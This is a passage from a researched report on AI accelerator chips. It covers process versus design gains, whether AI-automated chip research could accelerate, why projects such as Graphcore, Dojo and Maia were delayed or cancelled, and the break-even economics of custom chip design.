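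Design's contribution is easier to check over a single generation. NVIDIA's H100 and B200 use closely related versions of TSMC's 5-nanometer technology, so little of the gain from the H100 to the B200 can come from a new process. The table uses NVIDIA's rated figures without sparsity.

| Measure | H100 | B200 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,980 trillion | 4,500 trillion | 2.3 times |
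| The same, per large die | 1,980 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 1.14 times |
| Rated power | 700 watts | 1,000 watts | 1.4 times |
| 8-bit operations per second per watt | 2.8 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 1.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 3.35 terabytes | 8 terabytes | 2.4 times |
| Operations per second in the smallest format | 1,980 trillion (8-bit) | 9,000 trillion (4-bit) | 4.5 times |

Most of the B200's 2.3-fold gain in 8-bit speed comes from using two large dies instead of one. This helps a customer who wants fewer, faster GPUs. It helps less when wafers are scarce, because the B200 needs about twice as much silicon and does only 14% more 8-bit work per die. The B200 also does 1.6 times as much 8-bit work per watt, which makes it more useful when power is scarce.

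The new 4-bit format doubles the speed again for models that can use it. Of the 4.5-fold gain, the second die and the smaller format each account for 46%, and everything else accounts for 8%. Memory is faster mainly because the HBM is newer and there is more of it.

Rubin, the 2026 generation, also has two large dies, but it moved to TSMC's N3 process. NVIDIA says it trains models 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in the same 4-bit format, with 1.6 times as many transistors and 2.8 times the memory bandwidth. Rubin also draws perhaps 1.5 to 1.9 times as much power, so its speed per watt is roughly 1.8 to 2.3 times Blackwell's. TSMC says that moving from N5 to N3 cuts power by about a third at the same speed, which would raise speed per watt about 1.5 times. The new process could therefore account for half or more of Rubin's gain per watt, though the share is probably somewhat lower because Blackwell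 already used an improved version of N5.

Dally's 13% is an average over a long period. Process contributed almost nothing to the improvement from H100 to B200, but much more to the improvement from Blackwell to Rubin.

### Why other chips depended more on transistors

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) studied several kinds of specialized chip in *The Accelerator Wall*. They used the datasheets of 1,612 processors and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how much performance a chip should gain from the number, speed and energy use of its transistors. They then divided each chip's actual gain by this estimate. The result, which they call the chip specialization return, is the part of the gain that comes from better use of the transistors.

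| Chips | Total gain | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin miners, calculations per unit of chip area | 510 times | 1.7 times |
| GPUs, frame rates in games | 13–16 times | 1.0–1.6 times |
| Video decoders, pixels per second | Up to 64 times | Below 1 for the fastest chips |
| FPGAs running the AlexNet neural network | About 24 times | Up to 6 times, though not for the fastest designs |

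For the Bitcoin chips, better transistors account for 92% of the gain in logarithmic terms. The biggest design gain came when miners moved from ordinary processors to GPUs, then FPGAs and finally custom chips. The best custom chips did about 600,000 times as much work per unit of area as the original processor. After that move, further improvements came almost entirely from new process nodes.

Computer Architecture Today explains that some tasks limit what chip designers can change. A Bitcoin miner has to calculate one fixed function exactly, so its designers can't use numbers with fewer bits or skip part of the work. A neural network can often tolerate both, especially if its builders retrain it. That is why NVIDIA's designers could gain so much from changes that would have made a Bitcoin chip useless.

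The study's evidence on neural networks is thin, covering only a few years of work on FPGAs, whose basic circuits are fixed. The high returns there fit the researchers' view that new fields offer more design gains than mature ones. They expected those returns to level off, and projected that FPGAs running neural networks could become only another 2.1–3.4 times faster, assuming that 5 nanometers would be the last node. The industry has since moved on to 3 and 2 nanometers.

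They also found that the first GPU designs on a new node usually made worse use of their transistors than the last designs on the old one, and that later designs on the new node did better. If AI agents could explore a new node's possibilities more quickly, companies might get some of that later improvement in their first chip.

A later study, *Defying Moore*, agrees with Dally that design matters more for AI chips. It estimates that moving one design from a 12 to a 3 nanometer process, with the same memory bandwidth, would make arithmetic 14.5 times faster. But if an AI model spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% on reading memory and 10% waiting for small operations, the overall speed-up is at most 2.9 times, because the memory time doesn't shrink. From 7 to 3 nanometers, the gain is at most 1.45 times.

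The researchers checked the model against two real NVIDIA chips. It predicted that the A100 would run the language model BERT 2.3 times as fast as the older V100, and the measured figure was 2.1. Its prediction was less accurate for a recommendation model, at 1.8 times when the measured figure was 1.2. The researchers also describe a 12-nanometer design, Galileo, that could beat the A100 and H100, but that claim rests on modeling and simulation and can't be confirmed without building the chip.

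### Which design gains can be repeated

NVIDIA has already moved from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers and can't repeat that gain. Dally (2026) says the easy gains are gone, though he still sees room for several more doublings. The next table gives rough estimates of the room left in each of his categories.

| Cause | Gain over 12 years | Further room | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32 times | 2–4 times | Models lose accuracy with fewer bits |
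| Complex instructions | 13 times | 1.1 times | Little overhead is left to remove |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 1–2 times | Models need enough weights that are zero |
| More dies per package | 2 times | 2–4 times | Each die needs more wafers and power |

The estimate for complex instructions is the firmest. In NVIDIA's current GPUs, fetching and decoding instructions adds only about 11% to the energy of the arithmetic. Removing all of that overhead would make arithmetic 1.11 times as efficient, so complex instructions, which produced almost a third of the past gain, can add little more.

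Smaller formats already need extra tricks. With four bits, a chip can represent only 16 values. NVIDIA's 4-bit format gives every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which brings the true size to 4.5 bits per number. Engineers also choose the range carefully. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, it is better to cap those few and use the 16 values to represent the others more precisely. Dally says this makes four bits almost as accurate as six, and he thinks formats can go well below four bits.

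Even a perfect number format would have limited effect, because chips also use energy to move data. In a test accelerator built by Dally's researchers, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, so the chip would be only 1.9 times as efficient if arithmetic used none. Halving the number of bits would make the chip 2.6 times as efficient if it cut the energy for arithmetic to a quarter and the energy for everything else to half.

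Going by the table, and leaving out extra dies, these methods could improve performance by another factor of 2 to 9, compared with about 830 in the past 12 years. This estimate is too low if engineers find methods that nobody has tried. A similar list from 2012 might well have left out the matrix instruction. Dally's list of future directions includes logarithmic numbers, which turn multiplication into addition, and memory stacked on top of the processor.

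The test accelerator shows how much design might improve efficiency on a single process. Dally reports that it did 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt on a 5-nanometer process, about ten times the efficiency of the H100. But it used 4-bit numbers, half of its inputs were zeros, and it ran at very low voltage. At the bottom of its range, its clock ran at 152 MHz, compared with about 1,800 MHz for the H100. A full accelerator at that clock speed would need roughly 12 times as many arithmetic units to do the same number of operations per second, so the power savings would require many more wafers.

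### Ideas and hours of work

The largest gains came from ideas that changed what the chip calculates. According to the summary accompanying Dally's 2026 talk, designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years, while Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, says Dally leads a research team of just over 300 people. Cheap labor would save most of those person-years, but it would speed up improvement only if it also produced better ideas or got ideas into products sooner.

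Sparsity took a long time to reach a product. In 2015, Dally and a colleague showed that they could remove most of the connections in a neural network without losing accuracy. He then spent four or five years looking for hardware that could benefit from this, and published several ideas he now calls bad. One accelerator multiplied all the nonzero numbers by each other and sorted out the results afterward, which used too much energy. The scheme that worked allows at most two nonzero weights in every group of four, so the hardware can follow a regular pattern. NVIDIA first sold it in the A100 in 2020.

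AI agents could probably have tested these schemes in simulation within months, but they would have needed computing time to retrain models and check whether the models stayed accurate. Model builders also have to adopt the result, because a chip that skips zeros is no faster on a model unless its builders have created zeros to skip.

Automated search has so far produced smaller gains. OpenAI estimates that it reduced the cell area of Jalapeño's main arithmetic units by 10–13%. Google reported that its AI layout method shortened the wires in the blocks it placed on a recent TPU by about 6%. In 2022, NVIDIA reported that a learning system had designed adders up to 25% smaller than equally fast ones from a commercial tool.

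If arithmetic units take up 13% less area, a company can fit 15% more of them in the same space. This increase is a fifth of a doubling, about the same as the per-die gain in 8-bit speed from the H100 to the B200. A gain of that size would be valuable in every generation, but the same circuit can't keep shrinking by 13%. Searching over whole architectures could give larger gains. The prefill and decode example that Sankaralingam cites gave a 1.8–2.5 times improvement, though people came up with that idea.

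### Could better chips speed up their own improvement?

If AI did chip research, better chips could run more AI researchers, who would design still better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calls this the chip technology feedback loop. It defines chip technology as all the research and design work at NVIDIA, TSMC, ASML and other semiconductor companies.

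Whether such a loop speeds up depends on a number that they call *r*, which is how many times chip performance per dollar doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to performance. After research doubles, there are 2^*r* times as many researchers, but the next doubling requires twice as much work. It therefore takes

2^(1 − *r*)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 0.5, each takes 1.4 times as long as the last. If *r* is 3, each takes a quarter as long, so a first doubling of research that took 24 months would lead to a second in six months and a third in six weeks.

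Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) starts with an *r* of about 5, based on historical data, for a doubling of all research inputs, including equipment and materials. Forethought assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, which lowers *r* to 3. It then doubles *r* to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI researchers. It cuts this to 4 because the easiest discoveries come first, and makes a further, unspecified cut for approaching physical limits. It concludes that *r* is comfortably above 1 and gives the loop about a 65% chance of accelerating, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. The 65% is a judgment rather than a calculation, and Forethought calls the work a rough research note.

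### Objections to the estimate

The estimate covers much more than chip design. Suppose a third of the industry's thinking goes into designing chips and the rest into processes, machines and materials. If AI automated only the chip design, Forethought's method would start from 1 instead of 3. The later steps would raise that to 2 and then lower it to about 1.3, before the cut for physical limits. The one-third share is a guess, but the example shows that the case for acceleration is much weaker if AI can design chips but can't develop new processes.

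Past progress may also be a poor guide. For decades, each new node made transistors much cheaper. According to *Defying Moore*, moving from 12 to 3 nanometers shrinks a circuit to one-seventh of its area but only halves the cost per transistor, because the wafers are more expensive. Forethought lowers its estimate for such reasons. *r* could fall a long way from 4 before the loop stopped accelerating, but nobody has measured how far it has already fallen.

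Thinking and experiments also may not substitute for each other. Multiplying *r* by 60% assumes that extra thinking is still useful when the number of test wafers stays the same. When each test of a new transistor takes 40 days in the factory, ten times as many researchers would mostly produce more ideas waiting to be tested, even if AI chose the experiments better. Davidson and colleagues give the need for physical experiments as one reason AI will automate chip research later than software research.

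Manufacturing also delays the loop. Davidson and colleagues say that factories can begin making a new design within weeks, and estimate that it takes about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Starting within weeks is too optimistic for a leading-edge accelerator, since the masks alone take two to three months and the stages after design take 12–22 months in all. One turn of the loop could therefore take two years or more. If *r* is high, these delays wouldn't stop the acceleration, because each new generation could be a bigger step than the last, but improvements wouldn't arrive six weeks apart.

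Davidson and colleagues reply that AI would shorten these delays as it improved, and that the fastest parts of the loop would drive progress first. They note that a new chip design takes effect much sooner than research at ASML, whose machines have to be built and installed before use. This makes chip design the natural place for the loop to start, but it is also the part with the fewest easy gains left if the estimates for number formats and instructions are right.

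Physical limits could end the acceleration early. Davidson and colleagues think chips could improve about a hundredfold within the current technology, and perhaps a millionfold with entirely new kinds of hardware. A hundredfold gain is 6.6 doublings, so if *r* were 4, the industry would reach that limit before its total research had doubled twice. Going further would take new materials and devices, which would require more of the slow factory experiments.

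*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, finds no consensus on whether automated AI research would accelerate or level off, and warns that new data may not settle the question. For chips, some evidence should come sooner. If AI makes design ideas much easier to find, new accelerators should start to improve faster when compared on the same process, number format and silicon area. The B200 improved on the H100 by 14% in that comparison.

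## Why AI accelerator projects were delayed or cancelled

Many accelerator projects failed after the company had a working chip, so past cases can suggest how often faster design would have changed the result. The causes fall into six groups, and most projects had more than one.

| Cause | Examples | What cheap design labor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Late or faulty silicon | Intel's first Nervana chip, Microsoft's Maia 200 | A lot, if the delay came before tapeout |
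| New AI models that no longer suit the chip | Graphcore, Meta's first inference chip, Tesla's Dojo | A lot, if the company reacts to the change |
| Weak software | Intel's Gaudi | Little, but AI programmers could help |
| Too little memory, factory or data-center capacity | Groq | Little |
| Too few customers or too little money | Graphcore, Untether AI, Wave Computing | Reduce costs, but not find buyers |
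| Changes of plan or staff | Intel's Falcon Shores, Dojo, Meta's Olympus | Something, if engineers are the scarce resource |

These classifications are judgments based on incomplete evidence. Journalists report cancelled chips more often than chips that arrive a year late, so the list probably has too many cancellations and too few delays. Companies would also rather attribute a decision to customer feedback than admit that a chip was slow. The supply group may be small only because most of these projects ran into trouble before the current shortages.

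### Graphcore

Graphcore, a British startup founded in 2016, made a chip with more than a thousand small processors. Each had its own memory next to it on the die, so data traveled only a short distance. The second version, launched in July 2020, had 900 megabytes of this memory and no high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

That much memory was enough for the language models of the late 2010s. Google's BERT-Large, from 2018, has 340 million weights, which take up 680 megabytes at 16 bits each and fit on one chip. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in May 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at the same precision and would fill 389 of Graphcore's chips. Graphcore's systems could also store weights in ordinary memory outside the chip, but that memory was much slower than HBM.

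Graphcore's next chip, released in March 2022, had the same architecture and amount of memory as the previous one. It ran up to 40% faster, mainly because a second layer of silicon improved its power supply. The company had revenue of only $2.7 million that year and lost $205 million before tax. SoftBank bought it in July 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, which was less than investors had put in.

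SoftBank has since given Graphcore another $457 million, partly to turn laboratory projects into products, according to Ekonomim's *SoftBank’tan dev hamle*. Graphcore also plans to double its specialist staff in Britain and open engineering sites in India, so it still seems to need many human engineers.

Faster design might have saved Graphcore if the company had also switched to HBM. If it had started an HBM chip in June 2020, just after the GPT-3 paper, the 44-month schedule would have put volume production in February 2024, five months before the sale to SoftBank. If design had taken no time, production would have begun in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT started the rush for accelerators. Graphcore would still have needed new software and customers willing to leave CUDA, and judging by its revenue, few were willing.

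### Intel, from Nervana to Falcon Shores

Intel bought the startup Nervana in 2016 for more than $350 million. In October 2017, Intel's chief executive promised the first Nervana chip by the end of the year (Feldman, 2017, *Intel Will Ship First Neural Network Chip This Year*). That chip, Lake Crest, never went on general sale. By May 2018, Intel (2018) was calling it a prototype and promising its successor, Spring Crest, for 2019. Intel announced in November 2019 that Spring Crest was in production and shipping to customers, almost two years after the date promised for the first chip.

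A month later, Intel paid $2 billion for Habana Labs, which made competing chips. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Axes Nervana Just Two Months After Launch* reports that Intel stopped developing Spring Crest in January 2020. In a statement quoted by DCD, Intel said Habana's products used the same architecture and software for training and inference, so its engineers could work together on them. Naveen Rao, who ran Intel's AI business, said the decision followed customer input and that performance was not the driving factor (Tom's Hardware's *Intel Explains Why It Favored Habana over Nervana*). Rao had co-founded Nervana, so he had a reason to defend its chips.

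Habana's Gaudi line reached its third generation in 2024. Intel hoped to sell $500 million of Gaudi chips that year, about 0.4% of NVIDIA's expected revenue for nearly the same period, but missed the target. Intel's chief executive blamed the switch from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and "software ease of use", according to Constellation Research's *Intel defends Gaudi 3 as it misses 2024 sales targets*. In CRN's *Intel Cancels Falcon Shores AI Chip To Focus On ‘Rack-Scale Solution’*, one of Intel's sales partners said that no customers were asking for Gaudi and that learning to use it would have taken staff time away from NVIDIA's products.

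Intel planned Falcon Shores as the successor to Gaudi 3. It announced the chip in 2022 as a combined processor and GPU for 2024, then removed the processor and postponed the chip to late 2025. In January 2025, Intel decided to use it only for internal tests. Michelle Johnston Holthaus, then one of Intel's two interim chief executives, said the company had learned from Gaudi that "it's not enough to just deliver the silicon", because customers wanted complete racks (Fierce Sensors' *Intel pushes off from Falcon Shores, looks forward to 18A*). She also cited the chip's competitive position and the project's execution, which suggests that the lack of a complete rack wasn't the only problem.

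*Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Intel was still selling Gaudi 3, while Jaguar Shores, the successor to Falcon Shores, remained a longer-term plan. Customers were testing samples of another new chip, Crescent Island, but Intel had given no date for a broad launch. *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the chip's peak 8-bit speed as 1.3 quadrillion operations per second, about a thirteenth of Rubin's. Crescent Island is for ordinary air-cooled servers and uses LPDDR5X, the type of memory found in phones and laptops, so Intel doesn't have to secure HBM for it.

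Cheap design labor might have shortened the two-year delay at Nervana. It probably would not have prevented Intel from cancelling the later products, because Intel had already paid for much of their design. It dropped Spring Crest after launching it, and it had developed Falcon Shores far enough to use as a test chip. Each change of architecture also forced customers to adapt their software again. Cheaper design could have made this problem worse by making it easier for Intel to start another product line.

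### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla presented Dojo in August 2021 as a supercomputer for training its driving software on video. Tesla joined 25 of its D1 chips into a training tile. Like Graphcore, it relied on memory inside the processors. Each D1 had 440 megabytes, so a tile had 11 gigabytes, while a single H100 from 2022 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. Tesla first expected Dojo to be running in 2022 but started production only in July 2023. By January 2024, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was calling the project a long shot.

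Tesla closed Dojo in August 2025, after about 20 team members had left for DensityAI, a startup founded by former Dojo leaders. Musk said it made no sense to divide Tesla's resources between two very different chip designs, and called the second Dojo chip "an evolutionary dead end". Tesla kept working on its AI5 and AI6 chips, which mainly run trained models in cars and robots.

In January 2026, Musk said that Tesla would restart Dojo because the AI5 design was in good shape. The new chip, Dojo 3, appears on a roadmap that Tesla published in November 2026. It will use stacked HBM instead of memory inside the processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*. Tesla has not disclosed the chip's manufacturing process or memory capacity, so it is probably a long way from production. It is also unclear who will use the chip, since Musk said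 in August 2026 that SpaceX and xAI would use only NVIDIA hardware in their data centers.

Tesla's other chip plans have changed too. The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reports that Musk abandoned AI4.5, an intermediate chip for cars. In mid-2024, he expected the next chip, AI5, in the second half of 2025. AI5 has now taped out, and Tesla aims for volume production in 2027 (Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving*). Musk now plans to put AI5 in Tesla's robots and keep the older AI4 in its cars.

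Dojo is the best example here of a project that stopped because engineers were scarce. If Musk's explanation is right, Tesla closed Dojo because it couldn't staff two designs and restarted it once one of them was nearly finished. Cheap design labor would have let Tesla continue with both, and might also have made the loss of senior people less damaging, although they kept leaving after the restart. *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a hardware director left in August 2026.

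Tesla bought tens of thousands of NVIDIA's GPUs while it was developing Dojo. More engineers would have helped Tesla finish the second Dojo chip, but that chip might still have been worse than the GPUs.

### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft announced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. According to The Information, Microsoft had designed the chip before the boom in large language models and used it mainly for internal testing.

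In June 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft's next Maia chip had been delayed by at least six months, from 2025 to 2026. The report attributed the delay to design changes, too few engineers and high turnover, with some teams losing a fifth of their members. OpenAI had asked for new features that made the chip unstable in simulations. Microsoft announced the chip as Maia 200 in January 2026, which fits the reported delay.

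By October 2026, Microsoft's Maia 200 chip was running Copilot, OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative*. Microsoft plans to start producing Maia 300 in 2027 and expects it to generate 40% more tokens per megawatt than leading GPU systems, though nobody outside the company has tested this. Reuters reported that Microsoft had discussed capacity with TSMC for more than 300,000 Maia 300 chips in 2027, but a Microsoft manager said the figures didn't reflect the scale of the program. NVIDIA's hardware still handles most Copilot work, and Microsoft reportedly lags behind Google and Amazon in custom chips (The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip*).

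Cheap design labor would probably have helped Maia 200 more than any other chip described here. Most of its reported problems arose before tapeout. Agents could have made OpenAI's changes and repeated the tests while Microsoft replaced the people who left. In the 44-month example, halving the time from RTL to tapeout saves nine months, more than the minimum delay reported for Maia 200. A shorter project might also have let Microsoft specify Maia 100 later, when the importance of language models was clearer.

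### Meta's inference chips

Meta designed its first MTIA chip in 2020 to run recommendation models. Reuters later reported that an in-house inference chip, probably this one, had done poorly in a small trial. Meta cancelled a wide rollout in 2022 and ordered billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA GPUs. In 2023, it acknowledged that the first MTIA had trouble with more complex models.

Meta continued the program and in 2024 announced a second version that was already running recommendation models in its data centers. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes a later generation, Meta's first in-house chip for training.

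Meta's engineers tested another chip, code-named Iris, in only six weeks and found no major problems, according to a memo that Reuters saw. Meta planned to start manufacturing it in September 2026 (The Indian Express' *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*). Iris is probably the MTIA 400, because the MTIA 300 was already in production and the 450 and 500 have other code names.

The first 12 MTIA 450 chips arrived from TSMC on September 1, 2026, and engineers ran models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba on them that day. The chips performed within 2–3% of what simulations had predicted, according to Gestión's *Meta alista su propio chip de IA, así será “Astrid”*. Meta still had months of testing ahead and planned to begin deployment in the first half of 2027. MTIA 500 was about a month from the end of its design work and should reach data centers in late 2027. Meta therefore expects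 the stages after design to take roughly a year, and faster design would not shorten them.

Meta has also cancelled Olympus, a chip for both training and inference that was due in 2028 or 2029. Yee Jiun Song, who oversees the program, said Meta wanted to concentrate on inference, partly because a chip that did both could cost 30% more. If the extra cost was the main reason, cheap design labor would not have prevented the cancellation, because the extra cost would apply to every Olympus chip Meta made.

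If Meta's models became more complex while its first inference chip was being developed, specifying the chip later might have helped. But Meta already knew its own models better than an outside supplier could. Mint's *Bid to cut Nvidia dependence?* reports that Meta's AI researchers now tell its chip engineers what future models will need. This could improve the chips even if each project takes just as long.

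### Five smaller companies

The next table covers five American and Canadian startups. Many of these companies never gave firm public dates, so the promised dates are approximate.

| Company | What it planned | What happened | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | Next-generation chip in 2025 | New Groq chips in 2026, from NVIDIA | NVIDIA licensed its technology and hired its leaders in December 2025 | Too little capacity and money to grow alone |
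| Cerebras | Stock-market listing in 2024 | No listing before 2026 | OpenAI signed a contract worth more than $10 billion in January 2026 | Dependence on one customer |
| SambaNova | Systems for training large models | It turned to inference in 2025 and cut staff | Still makes chips | Too few customers for training |
| Untether AI | Samples of its second chip in early 2023 | Cards on sale in October 2024 | Closed in June 2025 | Too few customers and too little money |
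| Wave Computing | Systems on sale in 2017 | Only a few early customers | Bankruptcy in April 2020 | Too little money |

A company can give up its independence even when its technology is valuable. NVIDIA reportedly paid about $20 billion for the Groq deal. Groq had cut its 2025 revenue forecast from about $2 billion to $500 million, reportedly because it couldn't find enough data-center space. NVIDIA could supply the money and the capacity, and it had a rack of Groq chips in production by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia presents Groq 3 LPX architecture* (2026).

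SambaNova has found another route to customers, through Intel. *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026) lists SN50 chips among Intel's data center accelerators, and SN50 is the name of SambaNova's latest product. A small company can reach more buyers this way, although Intel has had trouble selling its own accelerators.

Faster design would have helped Untether AI most directly. Its cards went on sale about eight months before the company closed, so releasing them a year earlier would have given it about 20 months to find customers. That still might not have been enough, because by then most buyers wanted chips for large language models, and Untether had designed its cards mainly for smaller models.

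### What Google and Amazon did differently

Google says it designed, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months. That is less than the 20 months the 44-month example would still take if design took no time. The chip entered Google's data centers in 2015, long before AI agents could help with design. Google kept the chip simple. It only ran trained models, used an established 28-nanometer process and had ordinary memory instead of HBM. Google also didn't need to support outside customers.

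Google's own services could use the first TPU as soon as it worked. Google's programmers developed TensorFlow and its compiler alongside later TPUs, so each generation could build on the software for the previous one. Google first offered TPUs to cloud customers in 2018, after using them internally for about three years.

Amazon's Trainium had a weaker start. The first version became generally available in October 2022, but Amazon's cloud customers used it only 0.5% as much as NVIDIA's GPUs in 2023, according to an internal document reported by Business Insider. By startup standards, Trainium looked like a failure. Amazon released a second generation in December 2024 and a third a year later. Anthropic, which Amazon had partly funded with an $8 billion investment, became Trainium's most important user.

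An internal customer mainly lets a company survive a disappointing chip and try again. It doesn't guarantee success, since Microsoft and Meta had one and still struggled with their first chips. Graphcore had no internal customer, so it had to persuade investors to fund each new attempt. Intel had the money, but it kept changing architectures, so its customers and programmers gained less from one generation to the next.

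Cheap design labor could give startups more attempts at a successful chip. Suppose a startup has $700 million and each chip costs $400 million to develop, half of it for design labor. The startup can afford one chip, but it could afford three if design labor were free. If each chip independently had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from 30% to 66%. The real gain would be smaller because the attempts aren't independent. If customers rejected the first chip because their software runs on CUDA, they would probably reject the next two for the same reason.

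## Whether cheaper design produces more specialized chips

A company should build its own chip only if it will use enough copies to repay the one-time engineering cost (NRE). Cheap design labor lowers the number of copies it needs, so some uses that are now too small for a dedicated chip could get one. But labor is only part of the NRE, so that number falls by a smaller percentage than the price of labor does.

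### The break-even number

Let *v* be the amount each copy saves over its life, compared with the chip the company would otherwise have used for the same work. The company breaks even when it uses

*N* = NRE / *v*

copies. The figures in this table are illustrative and assume that each copy saves $2,000.

| | Labor at today's price | Labor 90% cheaper | Free labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design labor | $120 million | $12 million | $0 |
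| Tools and licensed blocks | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Masks and prototypes | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| **Total NRE** | **$200 million** | **$92 million** | **$80 million** |
| **Copies needed to break even** | **100,000** | **46,000** | **40,000** |

If labor became 90% cheaper, the break-even number would roughly halve. It would fall to 10,000 only if tools, licensed blocks, masks and prototypes also became 90% cheaper.

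Cheaper labor also makes mistakes relatively more expensive. A respin with another $30 million mask set raises the break-even number by 15% at today's labor price, from 100,000 to 115,000, but by a third with cheap labor, from 46,000 to 61,000. Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor had gone through 12 steppings by mid-2022, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, which warns that such delays could kill a startup.

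### What published cost estimates include

The best-known estimates of design cost come from the consulting firm International Business Strategies (IBS). Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* compares IBS's 2014 and 2018 figures. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* reports later IBS figures, and Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports the one for 2 nanometers.

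| Node | 2014 estimate | 2018 estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $85 million | $51 million | $40 million |
| 14–16 nm | $310 million | $106 million | – |
| 7 nm | – | – | $217 million |
| 5 nm | – | $542 million | $416 million |
| 3 nm | – | – | $590 million |
| 2 nm | – | – | $725 million |

The 2-nanometer figure includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. Without software, it would be $411 million. The full figure also assumes that the company has no existing designs to reuse, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. ETNews describes the IBS figures as maximum costs.

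Engineers object mainly that the cost estimates assume a company starts from scratch. Isadore Katz of Siemens told Semiconductor Engineering that companies such as NVIDIA adapt one architecture to a new node and then build a family of chips from it. One Arm customer saved 80 engineer-years by using Arm's ready-made designs. The estimates also tend to fall as a node gets older, and the one for 14–16 nanometers dropped by two-thirds in four years. Design & Reuse's *How Much Will That Chip Cost?* reported in 2014 that real costs were generally much lower than the projected $300 million.

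SemiAnalysis worked with several startups that built 7-nanometer chips for $50–75 million, including software, or about a quarter to a third of the IBS figure. Innovium, a maker of network chips, spent about $150 million on its first chip. It had spent roughly $257 million of investors' money by the time it was acquired in 2021, after three generations of chips.

Semiconductor Engineering still considers the IBS figures the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs. Startups usually build one fairly simple chip, while a large company may also pay for new circuits and a complete software platform. The example's $200 million is therefore plausible for an ambitious accelerator but too high for many smaller chips.

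Cheap labor lowers the break-even point by a larger percentage when the estimate includes software. If the company in the example also needs $100 million of programming labor, it breaks even at 150,000 copies. Making all labor 90% cheaper lowers that to 51,000, a cut of 66%, compared with 54% without software.

Some of the saving would be spent on computing. Frank Schirrmeister, then at the chip-design supplier Arteris, pointed out that AI tools make it easy to explore more versions of a design, and each version uses computing capacity. Spending an extra $20 million on computing would raise the break-even number from 46,000 to 56,000.

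### Why there could be many more designs

*Design Conductor* argues that companies don't build many possible chips because they would sell too few of them. Verkor, which published the paper, sells AI design work and so has an interest in this argument, but the arithmetic supports it, especially for older nodes. SemiAnalysis estimated that a mask set cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at 90 to 45 nanometers, more than $1 million at 28 and more than $10 million at 7. It expected the price to approach $40 million at 3 nanometers.

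Suppose developing a 28-nanometer chip costs $30 million for labor, $6 million for tools and licensed blocks, and $4 million for masks and prototypes. If each copy saves the company $200, it breaks even at 200,000 copies. Cutting labor costs by 90% lowers the break-even point by 68%, to 65,000 copies. Such a chip could suit a camera or a robot, but it would have trouble competing with a modern GPU on large language models.

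Companies can also share masks. In a shared wafer run, the foundry prints several customers' designs side by side with one mask set, and each customer gets a small number of chips. If 20 designs split a $10 million set equally, each pays $500,000. Sharing works well for testing small chips, but it doesn't help with an 800-square-millimeter accelerator, which leaves almost no room on the masks for other designs. A company that wants volume production usually has to buy its own masks.

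More designs wouldn't necessarily mean many more chips. Suppose ten times as many uses need at least 100,000 chips as need at least a million, the same ratio holds for any other tenfold difference in size, and the largest use needs 10 million. Lowering the break-even number from 100,000 to 46,000 then makes about 2.2 times as many designs worthwhile. But the added designs are all for uses that need fewer than 100,000 chips each, so the total number of specialized chips rises by only 17%.

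### Taalas and a chip for one model

The startup Taalas builds a model's weights into the chip's wiring, so each chip can run only one model. Its first chip, HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. Only two metal layers change from one model to the next, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). Taalas says it takes two months to turn a new model's weights into working cards. As with a metal-only respin, most of the design stays the same, so Taalas can spread the cost of that design across all the models.

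Taalas's founder, Bajic, claims in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that HC1 produces 17,000 tokens a second for one user, nearly ten times as many as competing hardware. Taalas ran that test itself. It stored Llama 3.1's weights in 3 and 6 bits, which made the answers somewhat worse. The model was 19 months old when Taalas presented the chip in February 2026. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls HC1 a technology demonstrator.

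A larger model needs many chips. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, and Taalas expects its next generation of chips to hold 20 billion each, so one copy would take 34 chips. Each of the 34 would hold different weights and presumably need its own two masks. At the earlier estimate of $146,000 per optical mask, the 68 masks would cost about $10 million. Spread over the chips, that is about $290 per chip for a customer that wanted 1,000 copies of the model and $5,800 for one that wanted 50.

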